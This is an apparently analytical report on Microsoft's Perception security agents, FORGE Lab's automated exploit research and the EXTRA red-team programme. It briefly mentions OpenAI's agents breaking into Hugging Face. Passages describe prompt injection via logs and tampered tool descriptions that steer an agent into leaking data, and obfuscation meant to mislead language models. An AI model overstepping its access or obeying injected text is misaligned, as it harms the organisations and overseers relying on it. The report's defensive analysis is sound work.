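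Parts of this were older than Perception. Raheja (2025), in *Introducing Microsoft Sentinel graph (Public Preview)*, described a graph that let both people and AI see an attack's "blast radius", meaning everything an intruder could reach from the first thing they compromised. According to Perception's product page, agents can also consult past incidents and policy decisions (Microsoft's *Project Perception*). These could help explain oddities, such as a server that looks dangerously exposed but has an approved exception and a second safeguard in front of it.

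#### What 100 trillion signals a day means

The figure shows that Microsoft observes an enormous amount of activity. A new method of attack is therefore likely to reach one of its customers early on, and Microsoft can then warn the others.

But a signal is not a standard unit. One sign-in can produce several records, and Microsoft did not say how it counts them or how many are useful. The total also covers all of its customers, so it doesn't show how complete Perception's data on any one customer is. If a company keeps half its servers outside Microsoft's tools, the same data is missing whether the worldwide total is 100 trillion or 10 trillion.

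Montenegro considered this context harder for a new rival to copy than the agents, but also less certain to work. The gaps in it tend to be equipment staff set up without telling anyone, unmanaged accounts and outdated inventories, where real intrusions often start. theCUBE Research's *Microsoft Just Described What AI-Native Cybersecurity Looks Like* agreed that shared context mattered more than the agents. It added that a security agent that misreads its context may approve access it should have blocked, a more serious mistake than a bad recommendation from a marketing agent.

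### What the red, blue and green agents do

Red agents attack, blue agents investigate and green agents make repairs. Microsoft calls this sequence a closed loop because the red agents can then test the corrected system.

Blue agents can start the work, as they did in the demonstrations Forrester described. They read reports about current attackers and passed them to red agents, which surveyed a web application and searched it for weaknesses. Blue agents then ranked the results and wrote new detections, which are rules that raise an alert when a certain behaviour occurs. A green agent connected to GitHub and opened a pull request, a proposed code change that a developer reviews before accepting it.

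In July, the blue agents decided what mattered. By November, the green agents were identifying the most important exposures, while the blue agents concentrated on alerts and attacks in progress (Microsoft, 2026).

### An invented case: the invoice program

This invented example shows how a finding might move through the system. A manufacturer has written its own web program for invoices. Staff upload a scanned invoice, and a converter turns the image into text. MDASH searches the source code and finds that the converter uses the width stated in the image file without checking it. If the stated width is too small, the converter writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. MDASH then makes an image that crashes the converter.

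MDASH's part ends there, and its finding enters Perception as one signal among several, though Kim described such findings as "very high-confidence". The report identifies a faulty line and includes a proof of concept, but it doesn't say where the company runs the program. The security context shows that one copy is on an isolated test machine and the other is on a server in the finance department.

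The red agent starts from the finance server and works in both directions. Looking backwards, it finds that the upload page is closed to the internet but open to all 4,000 employees, so an attacker would first need to steal one employee's password. Looking forwards, it finds that the converter runs under a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. Two years ago, during a move between data centres, someone gave this account administrator rights on a backup server and never removed them. The backup server holds the payroll records. The full path is:

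stolen password → invoice program → service account → backup server → payroll records

The agent can check that the network allows each connection and that the old rights still work. It cannot yet confirm the step from the invoice program to the service account, because MDASH has shown only a crash, not an exploit that takes control.

The blue agent now judges whether the path matters in this network. It finds no filter that would reject the malformed image. It checks for signs that somebody has already used the flaw and finds that the converter crashed twice last month, both times on files from the same broken scanner. The service account has not signed in anywhere unusual. MDASH has also reported a flaw in another program, which a code scanner would score as more severe because an attacker needs no password to trigger it. But that program runs only on a laboratory machine with no network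 connection, so the blue agent ranks the invoice flaw higher. It also writes a detection that raises an alert if the converter ever starts another program, something file conversion doesn't require.

The green agent proposes two changes. One is a pull request that makes the converter check the image's real size. The other removes the service account's leftover rights on the backup server. Removing the rights is quicker and probably more valuable, since it protects the payroll records even if someone finds another flaw in the converter. It could also break a forgotten nightly backup job, so an employee who knows the backup system has to approve the change. Afterwards, the red agent tries the path again.

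The weak points are in the agents' information about the environment rather than in their reasoning. If a contractor has an old copy of the invoice program on a server that no sensor covers, the agents will fix the copy they know about and report success. If the context omits an access right granted yesterday, the blue agent may dismiss an attack path that is open.

The case also assumes that the attacker already has a stolen password, although many intrusions begin with obtaining one. Montenegro raised this with Microsoft after seeing a demonstration built around SQL injection, in which an attacker's typed text runs as a database command, and cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. Both problems and their remedies can be expressed in code, unlike those of a caller who talks a help desk into resetting a password. Microsoft replied that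 the same agents could pursue credential theft, because the low cost of finding flaws was merging software security with the monitoring of live attacks. Montenegro found the answer reasonable but wanted to see it work. The launch demonstrations dealt only with web applications, so they provided no evidence either way.

### How Google's AI Threat Defense compares

deSouza (2026), in *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary*, set out Google's system as four steps: prepare, scan and prioritise, remediate, and monitor. In the first step, Wiz, which Google had bought for $32 billion, maps what a customer has exposed and its testing agent simulates attacks. Cheaper models then scan broadly, while leading models examine the riskiest applications. Wiz's map filters the results to those an attacker could reach. CodeMender writes the fixes, and the platform generates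 tests to verify each one before it goes live.

Google's system would handle the invoice case in much the same way. Wiz's map corresponds to Microsoft's security context, and CodeMender to the green agent's pull request. Wiz's Red Agent uses inside knowledge of the customer's cloud, whereas human red teams typically test from outside (ITPro's *The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes*). Perception's red agents have the same advantage. Yinon Costica, a founder of Wiz, told Computer Weekly that attackers should know much less about a company's systems than its defenders do, so defenders can win if they use AI against their own systems first. Inside knowledge will also reveal paths that outsiders would be unlikely to find, which makes the ranking step more important.

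Wiz built its business on securing cloud services, including those of Google's competitors, while Microsoft runs the account systems and Windows devices that most large organisations depend on. In a July 2026 survey that Montenegro cites, about 77% of 953 respondents had Microsoft security products. Microsoft is well placed to see the invoice path, which passes through a staff password, a service account and old administrator rights. Wiz would be better placed to see a path that ran through several cloud providers.

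According to Forrester, another difference was that Wiz gave users ways to coordinate its agents, while Perception's agents were designed to pass work to one another. Forrester made this judgement from demonstrations on the day of the announcement, and warned that demonstrations have limits. Montenegro added that buyers have no easy way to verify how well any of these products defends a network.

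### What changed from Security Copilot

Microsoft had introduced Security Copilot, its previous AI product for security teams, three years earlier. Copilot answers analysts' questions in a chat window, such as what a suspicious script does. Microsoft's product page for Perception calls Copilot "AI that assists" and Perception "AI that acts". The company continued to sell both and said they would work together.

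The slogan exaggerates the change from Security Copilot, which already had its own agents. Microsoft had described some of them as generating repair scripts and automating pull requests for customers' cloud systems, so the green agent's work in the July demonstration was not a new kind of work. Forrester had heard good reports of another existing agent, which sorts suspected phishing emails, but considered Perception much more complex.

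Perception added the connection between these jobs. With separate agents, the employee who reads the phishing verdict has to decide that the affected account needs checking, find out what the account can reach, and ask another team to restrict it. Perception's agents are meant to make those hand-offs themselves, using shared information. That would save a lot of routine work if it succeeds, but it also removes points at which a person would have looked at the evidence, so an early mistake can affect more of the later steps.

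### The case for machine speed

The reasoning behind Weston's slogan, "you need agents to fight agents", is that a better analyst won't help if attackers finish before the analyst has opened the alert. He told Axios, "We're not going to let the attackers have all the productivity increase", a remark that SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026) repeated.

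Two figures give the claim some support. In November Microsoft said that a phishing campaign had taken about 14 days a year earlier, while similar recent activity took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Google's threat analysts found that the time between a first break-in and the handover to a second attacker fell from eight hours to 22 seconds in three years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out new Security Operations agents* (2026).

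Both figures come from companies that sell automated defence, and neither measures a whole attack from entry to damage. Microsoft's figure compares two campaigns that it selected. Google's covers only the handover, which criminals can automate with a simple script, and the second attacker may still take days to act. Even so, a security team cannot confer in 22 seconds or reliably convene within 85 minutes, so there is a good argument for containing live attacks automatically.

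It is weaker for repairs. The leftover rights in the invoice case had been there for two years, and waiting until the next morning for somebody to approve their removal would add very little risk. Long delays are more dangerous than they used to be because attackers can find such weaknesses more easily, but the delays that matter are still measured in days, not seconds.

### The objection about human approval

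Montenegro's main reservation was that most of the value of such a system lies in acting without a person, but Microsoft had kept a person in the loop for those actions. The first preview did not include automatic repair. Later in the year, Microsoft planned to allow automatic steps that were reversible, such as isolating a machine, and to require human approval for riskier ones such as patching. Google's CodeMender had a similar limit, since a developer had to accept its patches.

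If the agents propose 200 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review carefully, the reviews take more than 33 hours, or about a full working day for four people. With only one reviewer, either most of the changes wait or the reviewer starts approving them unread. Faster agents make the queue longer. Montenegro reports Microsoft's claim that one workflow compresses about 146 hours of specialist time. Most of that saving could remain even if approval were slow, but the defence would not operate at machine speed as promised.

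Montenegro nevertheless thought Microsoft was right to hold back, because the hard part is earning enough trust to let an agent act. Forrester also saw a technical reason for caution, which is that agents can respond differently to the same situation, and in a chain of agents one failure can cause others. If each of ten successive steps were right 95% of the time and nothing caught the errors, the chain would be right only about 60% of the time. Perception's rate should be better because its blue agents exist partly to catch errors, but they read the same context as the red agents, so any mistake in it would affect both. Forrester advised customers to give each agent only the permissions its task requires and to prevent irreversible actions, citing the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

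Prompt injection is another risk, because attackers write some of the file names, email subjects and web requests that end up in logs. UNU wanted evidence of how the controls behave when an agent is "wrong, manipulated, or acting on bad signal", and noted that Microsoft had published none in the first days of the preview. In its July announcement, Microsoft promised that humans would stay "firmly in control" but did not discuss this kind of manipulation.

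Microsoft's planned order of release is sensible on these grounds. Isolating a machine is most useful during a live attack, when a few minutes' delay can matter, and somebody can reverse it if the agent was wrong. Patching can usually wait for a review. But even a reversible action can do harm while it lasts. Cutting off a hospital's medication system could injure patients, while an office laptop going offline for an hour is only a nuisance, so a customer has to decide which machines an agent may isolate as well as which actions it may take.

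## The FORGE Lab and the External Red Team Alliance

The FORGE Lab does the research behind MDASH. Taesoo Kim, who joined Microsoft after Team Atlanta's contest win, described the lab's mission at the launch as a move "from AI-assisted vulnerability discovery to autonomous security research", according to Infosecurity Magazine. FORGE therefore aims to take people out of the search for software flaws. By contrast, Microsoft's argument for the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) is that testing AI systems takes more people with a wider range of knowledge.

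Microsoft has given two versions of what FORGE stands for. On launch day, its interview with Kim used "Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploration", as Georgia Tech does. By September, the same page had "Exploitation" instead of "Exploration", which better describes what Kim wants the lab to do.

### Exploits as a measure of severity

In AI-assisted research, a model flags suspicious code and a person works out whether it matters. MDASH already automates part of that judgement by writing a proof of concept. Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that the next step was to generate exploits automatically, so the system could also determine what an attacker would gain.

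A working exploit shows that a flaw is at least as serious as what the exploit achieves. In the earlier invoice example, an exploit would have confirmed the step from the image converter to the service account, which a crash alone could not have done. A failed attempt is less informative, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.

### Exploits as a test of a patch

Kim also wants to run the exploit against the repaired program, and called this "one of the very objective metrics" for judging a patch. The exploit either still works or it doesn't, so nobody has to decide whether the new code looks sensible.

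Replaying the original crash is objective too, but it tests only one input. Suppose a program reserves space for 100 characters and the proof of concept sends it 500. A careless patch might reject anything longer than 400. The original input would no longer crash the program, so the patch would pass, although an input of 300 characters would still overflow the space. An agent trying to exploit the flaw can read the patch, notice the gap and try 300.

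This test can prove that a patch failed, but not that it fixed the flaw. Exploits often depend on exactly how a program arranges its memory, and almost any change to the program may disturb that arrangement. An exploit can therefore stop working while the flaw remains.

The study of the DARPA contest suggests how much the test might help. Of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check, 20 were wrong (38%). If an exploit-writing agent caught half of the wrong ones, 10 of the remaining 43 patches would still be wrong (23%). If it caught four-fifths, 4 of the remaining 37 would be wrong (11%). These catch rates are invented, and the higher one might be out of reach because some of the wrong patches closed the hole but damaged the program. An exploit cannot detect that kind of mistake, so developers would still need ordinary tests and some human review.

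### Why the same ability is dangerous

An agent that can write an exploit to test a patch can also write one to attack machines that lack the patch. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (2026) reports that an attacker can now turn a vulnerability into a working exploit within hours, while 38% of critical exposures from the company's monthly updates remain unpatched for more than five days. Anyone who stole FORGE's exploits on the day of an update could use them against many unpatched machines.

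The danger depends largely on when the agents find a flaw. Before a product ships, an exploit threatens almost nobody, because no customer is running the faulty code. If the flaw is in a version of Windows that people already use, attackers could use the exploit against them until they install the fix. The case for automatic exploits is therefore strongest in Microsoft's development process, where MDASH already scans new code. Using them on released software can also be justified, since attackers will build similar tools whether or not Microsoft does, but the lab then has to guard its results as carefully as its methods.

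Companies sometimes obfuscate software before release, rewriting it so that it works as before but is hard for a person to follow. Kim said AI systems are very good at undoing this, and suggested that researchers try to slow attackers down by looking for forms of obfuscation aimed at language models, such as misleading names or a more tangled order of steps.

The effect may not last. Meaningless names confused the models in Team Atlanta's early tests, but not in later ones. Obfuscation would also hinder customers and independent researchers who want to check software they didn't write.

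### Programs without source code

Kim's other main project, which he calls binary support, aims to make systems like MDASH work on programs that come without source code. Developers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the form that a computer runs. The binary usually lacks the developers' comments and many of the names they gave to functions and data. Kim gave the example of Windows device drivers, which let Windows communicate with hardware and many of which come without source code.

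MDASH depends heavily on information in the source code that the compiler removes. In the Windows key-exchange flaw described earlier, the best clue was that similar code elsewhere in the source handled a copy correctly. An agent with only the binary would first have to recognise that the two passages were meant to do the same job.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tests AI systems on finding flaws in twelve parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in their default settings. Untrusted data can reach these parts through files, disk images, requests from other programs, or a network. Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs the structure of a binary, identified between 1,097 and 34,984 functions in each target. Each proof of concept must work again on a fresh virtual machine, which rules out crashes that depend on something peculiar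 to the first machine.

Reading that much code is now affordable. If each function took 2,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, the largest target would be about 70 million tokens and cost roughly $7 to read at Microsoft's listed price for MAI Cyber 2 Flash. Connecting functions that are far apart is the difficult part, because a model can process only a small part of the program at once.

Progress here would help Microsoft check other companies' drivers. It would also weaken the protection companies get from keeping source code secret, which Childs thought still made flaws harder for AI to find.

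### The flaws that AI still handles badly

Kim said AI agents still find side channels and departures from a formal specification difficult. These flaws are hard for different reasons. A standard example of a side channel is a password check that compares one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with more correct letters at the start takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who can measure the delay can work out the password letter by letter. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 guesses, compared with about 209 billion possible passwords.

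Each line of that check is correct, and the program always gives the right answer. To spot the problem, an agent has to reason about how long the code takes to run on a real machine, which the source code doesn't show directly. An input that exploits the leak doesn't crash the program, so the usual proof of concept doesn't help.

A specification is a document that defines how, for instance, two programs must communicate. Its wording is precise and formal, and a flaw may be a single condition the programmer left out. Kim's explanation is that language models are designed to handle looser, unstructured material, but here they have to process the specification's exact wording and the messier code together.

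For now, these gaps limit what such systems can do autonomously. A system that finds only flaws it can demonstrate with a crash won't report any others, and its users may take the lack of reports as a sign that the code is safe.

### What FORGE had published by December 2026

In its first months, the lab produced results in Linux, the Rust programming language and Windows. *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026) describes how the group was extending its work from Windows to the Linux kernel. Linux is a useful test of MDASH because its developers don't work for Microsoft and decide for themselves which reports deserve a fix.

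FORGE had sent 59 bug reports to the Linux kernel's developers, and they had merged 38 fixes, when Zhang (2026) described the results in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*. Thirty-three of the flaws received a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The lab also demonstrated eight exploits that let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it.

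The number of fixes was 64% of the number of reports. Anthropic's figure was about 12%, but its reports went to hundreds of projects, many of which probably have few developers, so the difference may reflect the recipients' capacity more than the quality of the tools. The eight exploits are the clearest sign of progress on Kim's programme. Even if each one used a different reported flaw, they would cover only about one report in seven, so using exploits to measure severity was not yet routine.

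Zhang also discusses the difficulty of getting from an AI-generated finding to a confirmed vulnerability and an accepted repair. Kernel developers have since changed how they handle such reports. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reports that they now handle flaws found with AI in public, without an embargo period to keep the flaw secret while they prepare a fix. The reasoning is that AI tools find the same flaws so quickly that secrecy only delays the repair. If several people can find a flaw in the same week, an attacker probably can too. But the rule makes a finished exploit more sensitive, because attackers may learn of the flaw before a patch exists.

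The research on Rust used Hyenas, which *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes as the lab's research version of MDASH. Rust is designed to prevent memory errors, and its compiler rejects most code that could cause them. But the standard library, which most Rust programs use, contains sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler relies on the programmer to follow the rules. Hyenas helped the lab find several places where the code broke those rules, including some where a program written entirely in safe Rust could corrupt memory.

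Bae sorted the mistakes into three patterns. In the first, unsafe code depends on other code not panicking, Rust's term for stopping on an error. If that code panics halfway through an operation, the library may be left with half-moved data and free the same memory twice. In the second, the library relies on code supplied by its user, which might report ten items but return twelve. The third is misplaced trust in the underlying operating system. Bae considers the first two patterns familiar but still difficult, and considers flaws of the third kind to be newly "within reach".

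A research paper on Hyenas, posted on 2 December, listed 266 CVEs, 225 of them in Windows and the rest in Linux and several open-source projects. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Hyenas Found 225 Hidden Windows Flaws*, reports that Microsoft's researchers built the system with collaborators at Arizona State University and the University of California, San Diego. Hyenas has a library of 151 specialised auditor agents. The researchers rated 196 of the 266 flaws critical or high and said that patches existed for all of them.

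Some of these discoveries predate December. One of the two flaws that Faisal singles out is a double free in the Windows service for encryption keys, apparently the one Microsoft credited to MDASH in May. If the 225 include all 26 Windows flaws that Microsoft had listed by June, about 199 came later, which is still a large increase.

But it explains only a small part of the growth in Microsoft's monthly updates. The October and November releases together contained about 2,490 new vulnerabilities, so even if all 225 had been among them, they would have made up only 9%. Other teams at Microsoft also run MDASH on their own code, and their findings may not be in the paper's count.

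### Microsoft's AI Red Team and its blind spots

EXTRA belongs to a different part of Microsoft. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Guidance and Resources for AI Red Teams* dates the company's dedicated AI Red Team to 2018, although Microsoft says its work in this area began more than two decades ago. The team originally looked mostly for conventional security flaws in AI systems. It later took on risks specific to AI and tested both Microsoft's Copilot assistants and open-source models, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's own baddie team 'attacked' more than 100 generative AI products*.

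A central team can miss failures because its testers lack local or specialist knowledge. A tester in Seattle who is checking whether a chatbot spreads dangerous rumours can have the prompts translated into Tamil, but the translation probably won't contain the slang or coded terms that people in Chennai would use. The tester may also misjudge the replies. A sentence about a contaminated well could look harmless in English but incite violence in a district where the same rumour has done so before. A tester with no medical training may not notice that a confident answer gives the wrong dose.

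The AI Red Team documented part of this problem in its 2025 paper, *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team had tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Microsoft had used only English in the final stage of training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals carried over to the other three languages surprisingly well. The team cautioned that this might not hold for languages with much less training text, and that testers would have to rethink what counts as harm in different political and cultural settings.

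That result gives mixed support to the case for EXTRA. Translation worked better than a sceptic might have expected, at least in languages with plenty of training data. The remaining uncertainty is about the languages and places that a single company's team is least able to cover. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads an AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, said in Microsoft's announcement that more capable models create new risks "particularly in low-resource settings".

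### EXTRA's two parts

The first part of EXTRA is a set of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The second is a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who can join Microsoft's red teaming when a test needs expertise in a particular language, type of attack or field. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the AI Red Team, introduced both in a Microsoft post.

Two of the labs have disclosed the size of their gifts. NYU (2026) announced that its Alignment Research Group, led by Sam Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren, had received $25,000 for research on the longer-term effects of deploying highly capable AI. Pistorius reports the same amount for Emily Tseng's Sociotechnical Safety Lab at the University of Washington. If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000, but Microsoft has not published a total, and other labs may have received different amounts.

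For comparison, Microsoft paid a record $20 million in a year to people who reported flaws in its software, Endicott (2026) reported in August in *Microsoft paid $20 million to security researchers in biggest-ever bug bounty payout*. The illustrative total for EXTRA is a little over 2% of that. A gift of $25,000 could pay for computing time or a short project, but it would not cover a full-time researcher for a year at most American universities. The sum looks smaller still given what Kim told Microsoft's interviewer, that companies often have more data, computing power and engineering support than academics can imagine.

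### Whether unrestricted money protects independence

Microsoft argues that a gift without conditions lets the lab control its research. The company wrote that it did not want to steer the work towards its products or "predefined deliverables". A lab can therefore spend the money studying a competitor's model, or publish results that embarrass Microsoft, without breaking an agreement. The gifts' small size also helps, since few labs would come to depend on $25,000.

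A sponsor can influence research by choosing sympathetic researchers, even if it sets no conditions on spending and doesn't tell them what to find. Microsoft's announcement does not explain how it chose the labs. Tseng had been a postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research and contributed to the company's AI safety work before joining the university in spring 2026. This is not evidence of favouritism, because people with relevant experience often have such ties, but a published selection process would make it easier to judge whether there was any.

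Microsoft has been more specific about university funding before. Its Security AI Academic Program once offered up to $150,000 in total for one or more research projects. The terms in Microsoft's *Security, Privacy & Cryptography research area*, apparently for the same programme, required a proposal and a budget but let the winners decide how to spend the money. Microsoft would not give them access to non-public data, and expected the results to be open for anyone to use.

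Access to models probably matters more than the money. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto said in the EXTRA announcement that such partnerships give researchers access to frontier technology, but Microsoft did not say whether the labs would be able to test unreleased models or examine models' internals. A lab without such access can test only what any customer can use. Access made a difference in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, where time inside OpenAI let METR correct the company's first account.

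In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that company-run access programmes represent too few communities, provide too little funding and lack independence from the company's interests. They wanted AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts. EXTRA's spread over six continents partly addresses the concern about representation, and the absence of conditions partly addresses the one about independence. The gifts seem too small to resolve the funding concern, and Microsoft's announcement did not include the promise the researchers wanted.

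EXTRA's specialists take part in Microsoft's own tests, so they may see more than the labs do, but they probably have less freedom to talk about it. Microsoft has not announced whether they can publish what they find or how it will pay them.

| Arrangement | Who does the testing | What Microsoft provides | What happens to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXTRA gifts | University labs that Microsoft selected | $25,000 in the two known cases | Each lab decides |
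| EXTRA network | Outside specialists | A place in its red teaming; other terms unannounced | Unannounced |
| Bug bounties | People who find flaws in its products | Payment for qualifying reports | Microsoft can fix the flaw |
| Work with the US government | Microsoft and government experts together | Technical expertise and experience | Shared methods, datasets and workflows |

The last row refers to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), which describes joint work on more systematic and repeatable ways to test AI systems for misuse and unexpected behaviour. At the same time, Microsoft announced a partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute. Governments can negotiate for access that an individual lab would struggle to get, but they have their own priorities, including national security.

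In its EXTRA announcement, Microsoft compared outside AI testing to the way independent researchers find and report software flaws. When FORGE reported flaws to the Linux developers, the accepted fixes and CVE numbers became public, so outsiders could see how the developers had responded. But Microsoft has not committed to responding to what EXTRA's labs find, or to keeping a public record of the failures they report and what it did about them.

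Neither Microsoft nor the labs appear to have published any findings credited to EXTRA by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for academic research. The programme's effects are also hard to trace because the money comes without conditions, so a lab can use it for a study without naming the source.

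## From preview to product, August to December 2026

Microsoft opened a preview of Project Perception to customers on 3 August 2026, a week after announcing it. On 17 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft renamed the product Microsoft Perception and declared it generally available, meaning ready for ordinary business use. The preview had lasted fifteen weeks, which is short for a system that can change accounts and settings across a whole organisation.

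### Who could join the preview

Published accounts differ on who could use Perception in August. Foley wrote on the day of the announcement that the preview would open to business customers already testing MDASH. CRN called it a private preview, and Forrester said only a select group of customers would have access. The day after the preview opened, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) described it as public but said Microsoft had not published detailed eligibility requirements.

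On its product page, Microsoft said only that the agents were "now in preview". The most useful description is probably "limited public preview", which Trent (2026) used in *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security* on 28 August. That would fit most of the accounts, since Microsoft could have advertised the preview to everyone and still restricted who joined. The private preview of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash may have added to the confusion. It is unclear whether a company had to be testing MDASH before it could try Perception.

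### What went on sale in November

General availability did not cover everything Microsoft had described in July. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) listed four blue team agents and the Recon Agent as generally available. Judging by its name, the Recon Agent is presumably a red agent that surveys a network for weaknesses.

That list includes no green agents. Microsoft still described them as part of the product, so customers may have had some in a less finished form. A buyer should ask which ones are ready, because without green agents the system can find and investigate problems, but other tools or people have to fix them.

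Microsoft described three agents that do blue team work. The Triage Agent sorts alerts and explains its verdicts. The Attack Investigation Agent takes the serious cases, reconstructs what the intruder did and when, and recommends a response such as isolating a laptop. The Detection Authoring Agent writes rules that raise an alert if the same behaviour occurs again. Customers can now set triggers that start triage and investigation before an analyst opens the alert.

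Vulnerability shielding, still in preview, is meant to protect systems that their owners can't patch yet. Such protection is clearly needed. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) cites Microsoft's count of more than 1,000 vulnerabilities fixed in the November updates, compared with fewer than 100 in March. A company with enough staff to test the March patches would probably have fallen behind by November.

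Microsoft also gave Perception a more prominent place among its products. The company's main security post for the conference was titled *Security for the agentic era, powered by Microsoft Perception* (Holeček, 2026). During the preview, the product menu on Microsoft's security website had listed Security Copilot, the older chat assistant. By 3 December the menu listed Perception and no longer listed Security Copilot, which Microsoft still sold at a separate price.

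### How well the agents judge alerts

In August UNU argued that Perception's performance, governance and economics were all unproven, and warned customers about depending on one supplier. On performance, it mainly said that a good benchmark score does not establish that a system can rank risks or avoid false alarms in a real company. The benchmark scores were for MDASH rather than Perception, and Microsoft qualified them ten days after the preview opened.

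Microsoft's main new figure came at Ignite, where it said the Triage Agent could handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. This is the share of alerts on which the agent can reach a verdict, and it doesn't measure how accurate those verdicts are.

To see why the difference matters, suppose that a company gets 1,000 alerts a day and the agent handles 800 of them. Suppose also that 16 of the 800 are real attacks and that the agent is right 95% of the time, for attacks and harmless alerts alike. (All these figures except the 80% are invented.)

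| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent confirms | about 15 | about 39 | about 54 |
| Agent dismisses | about 1 | about 745 | about 746 |
| Agent cannot handle | not known | not known | 200 |

Analysts would then read about 254 alerts instead of 1,000, but the agent would dismiss a real attack on four days out of five. If it were right 99% of the time, it would dismiss one about every six days.

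Even the lower accuracy could be an improvement, because a team that cannot get through 1,000 alerts a day already misses attacks among the alerts it never reads. A fair comparison sets the agent's misses against the team's. Microsoft did not give an accuracy figure with the 80%.

Customers will find it hard to measure missed attacks with spot checks. If an analyst rechecked 300 dismissed alerts and found no attacks, as many as 1% of dismissed alerts could still be attacks (at 95% confidence), or about seven a day in this example. Testing the agent on known attacks and counting how many it catches is more efficient. UNU suggested comparing Perception's findings with a company's past incidents and with the results of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. TechRepublic recommended also recording how often staff have to correct the agents and how long they spend reviewing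 the agents' work.

In Microsoft's Ignite post, Karsten Bode, a security architect at the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD, said the Triage Agent covered many incidents and gave analysts "a helpful foundation" for faster decisions. This suggests that one large customer found the agent useful in its daily work, but Microsoft chose the quotation, and Bode gave no figures for time saved or mistakes made. It is unclear whether anyone outside Microsoft has measured the agents' accuracy on a customer's network.

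Any such measurement would need to compare Perception with the automation already available. In July, before the preview, Microsoft's Aarti Borkar said that security firms working with the company could resolve 60% to 70% of incidents automatically, CRN reported. That range isn't directly comparable with the 80%, because an incident usually combines several alerts and resolving it involves more than triage, but it does mean that a good deal of automation already existed. A customer who compares Perception with an analyst working by hand will credit it with savings that older tools could have made.

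### Playbooks, sessions and permissions

UNU's second concern was governance, meaning who may instruct the agents and who answers for the result. Microsoft documented quite a lot about this, most of it starting with the playbook, a reusable plan for one security goal. A customer picks a playbook or describes the goal in a chat window, and Perception assigns the agents.

Each piece of work takes place in a session, which UNU describes as a record of what the agents did, what they recommended, and where a person approved or intervened. Every agent has its own identity, much as an employee has a user account, so the organisation can give each agent different permissions and trace an action to the agent that took it. Microsoft says agents run by default with "least-privilege access", so each one should be able to reach only what its task requires. Separate roles determine which staff can deploy,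 configure or work with the agents.

The agent can be made to wait for a person before taking a high-impact action. The reviewer can read its reasoning and then approve the action, reject it, suggest an alternative or stop the session. *Microsoft Perception coordinates security response agents* (Daws, 2026) reported that Microsoft kept human approval for these actions when the product left preview.

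The customer has to decide which actions count as high-impact and need approval. *Microsoft's Project Perception makes a statement on Agentic AI defense*, a post by WWT, a technology reseller that works closely with Microsoft, advised companies to define which actions need approval, and who is accountable for them, before using the agents more widely. If a company classes too few actions as high-impact, the agents will make risky changes alone, and if it classes too many, it will face the approval overload described earlier.

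### One mistaken repair

The invented invoice program from earlier can be used to test these controls. A service account had administrator rights on a backup server, apparently left over from a move between data centres, and the green agent proposed removing them. Suppose that a script actually uses those rights every night to copy the payroll records to the backup server, but runs on a machine that Perception's sensors don't cover. The proposed repair would stop the payroll backups.

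| Control | It catches the mistake if | It misses the mistake if |
|---|---|---|
| Playbook | The customer chose one that only investigates, so no agent proposes a change | The customer chose one that makes repairs |
| Permissions | The green agent has no authority over the backup server | The customer gave it that authority for repairs of this kind |
| Approval | The reviewer knows about the script or asks the backup team | The reviewer relies on the agent's explanation |
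| Stopping the session | Somebody notices a failure while the session is still running | The session ends in the afternoon and the script fails at night |
| Activity log | Never in advance, but it lets staff trace the failure to the change | Nobody notices that the backups have stopped |

Permissions are good at stopping an agent from working in the wrong place, but they help less here because the agent is doing its assigned job, on a server where it has authority, with bad information. Approval offers the best chance of catching the mistake, provided the request reaches the right person. A security analyst would see a plausible argument for removing old rights that looked unused. Someone from the backup team might recognise the account and suggest replacing its administrator rights with permission only to write backup files. That would keep the backups running and make the stolen account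 much less useful.

The red agent's retest would not reveal a problem with the backups, because it only tries the attack path again. It would find the path closed and report that the repair had worked. A customer therefore also needs ordinary operational checks, such as an alert when a nightly job fails.

UNU also asked what happens when a repair has to be reversed. It is unclear how much of the reversal Perception can do itself. In this case, an administrator could restore the rights in a minute, but nobody could recreate the backups that the script had failed to make in the meantime, and the company might not discover they were missing until it needed them.

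An attacker could also cause an agent to make a mistake. An AI agent learns what a tool does from a written description, and Microsoft has warned, according to TechRepublic, that someone who tampers with the description can steer an authorised agent into disclosing data. The action might look normal in the log because the agent had permission to use the tool. Setting narrow permissions in advance would limit how much data the agent could disclose.

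### Stopping an agent mid-task

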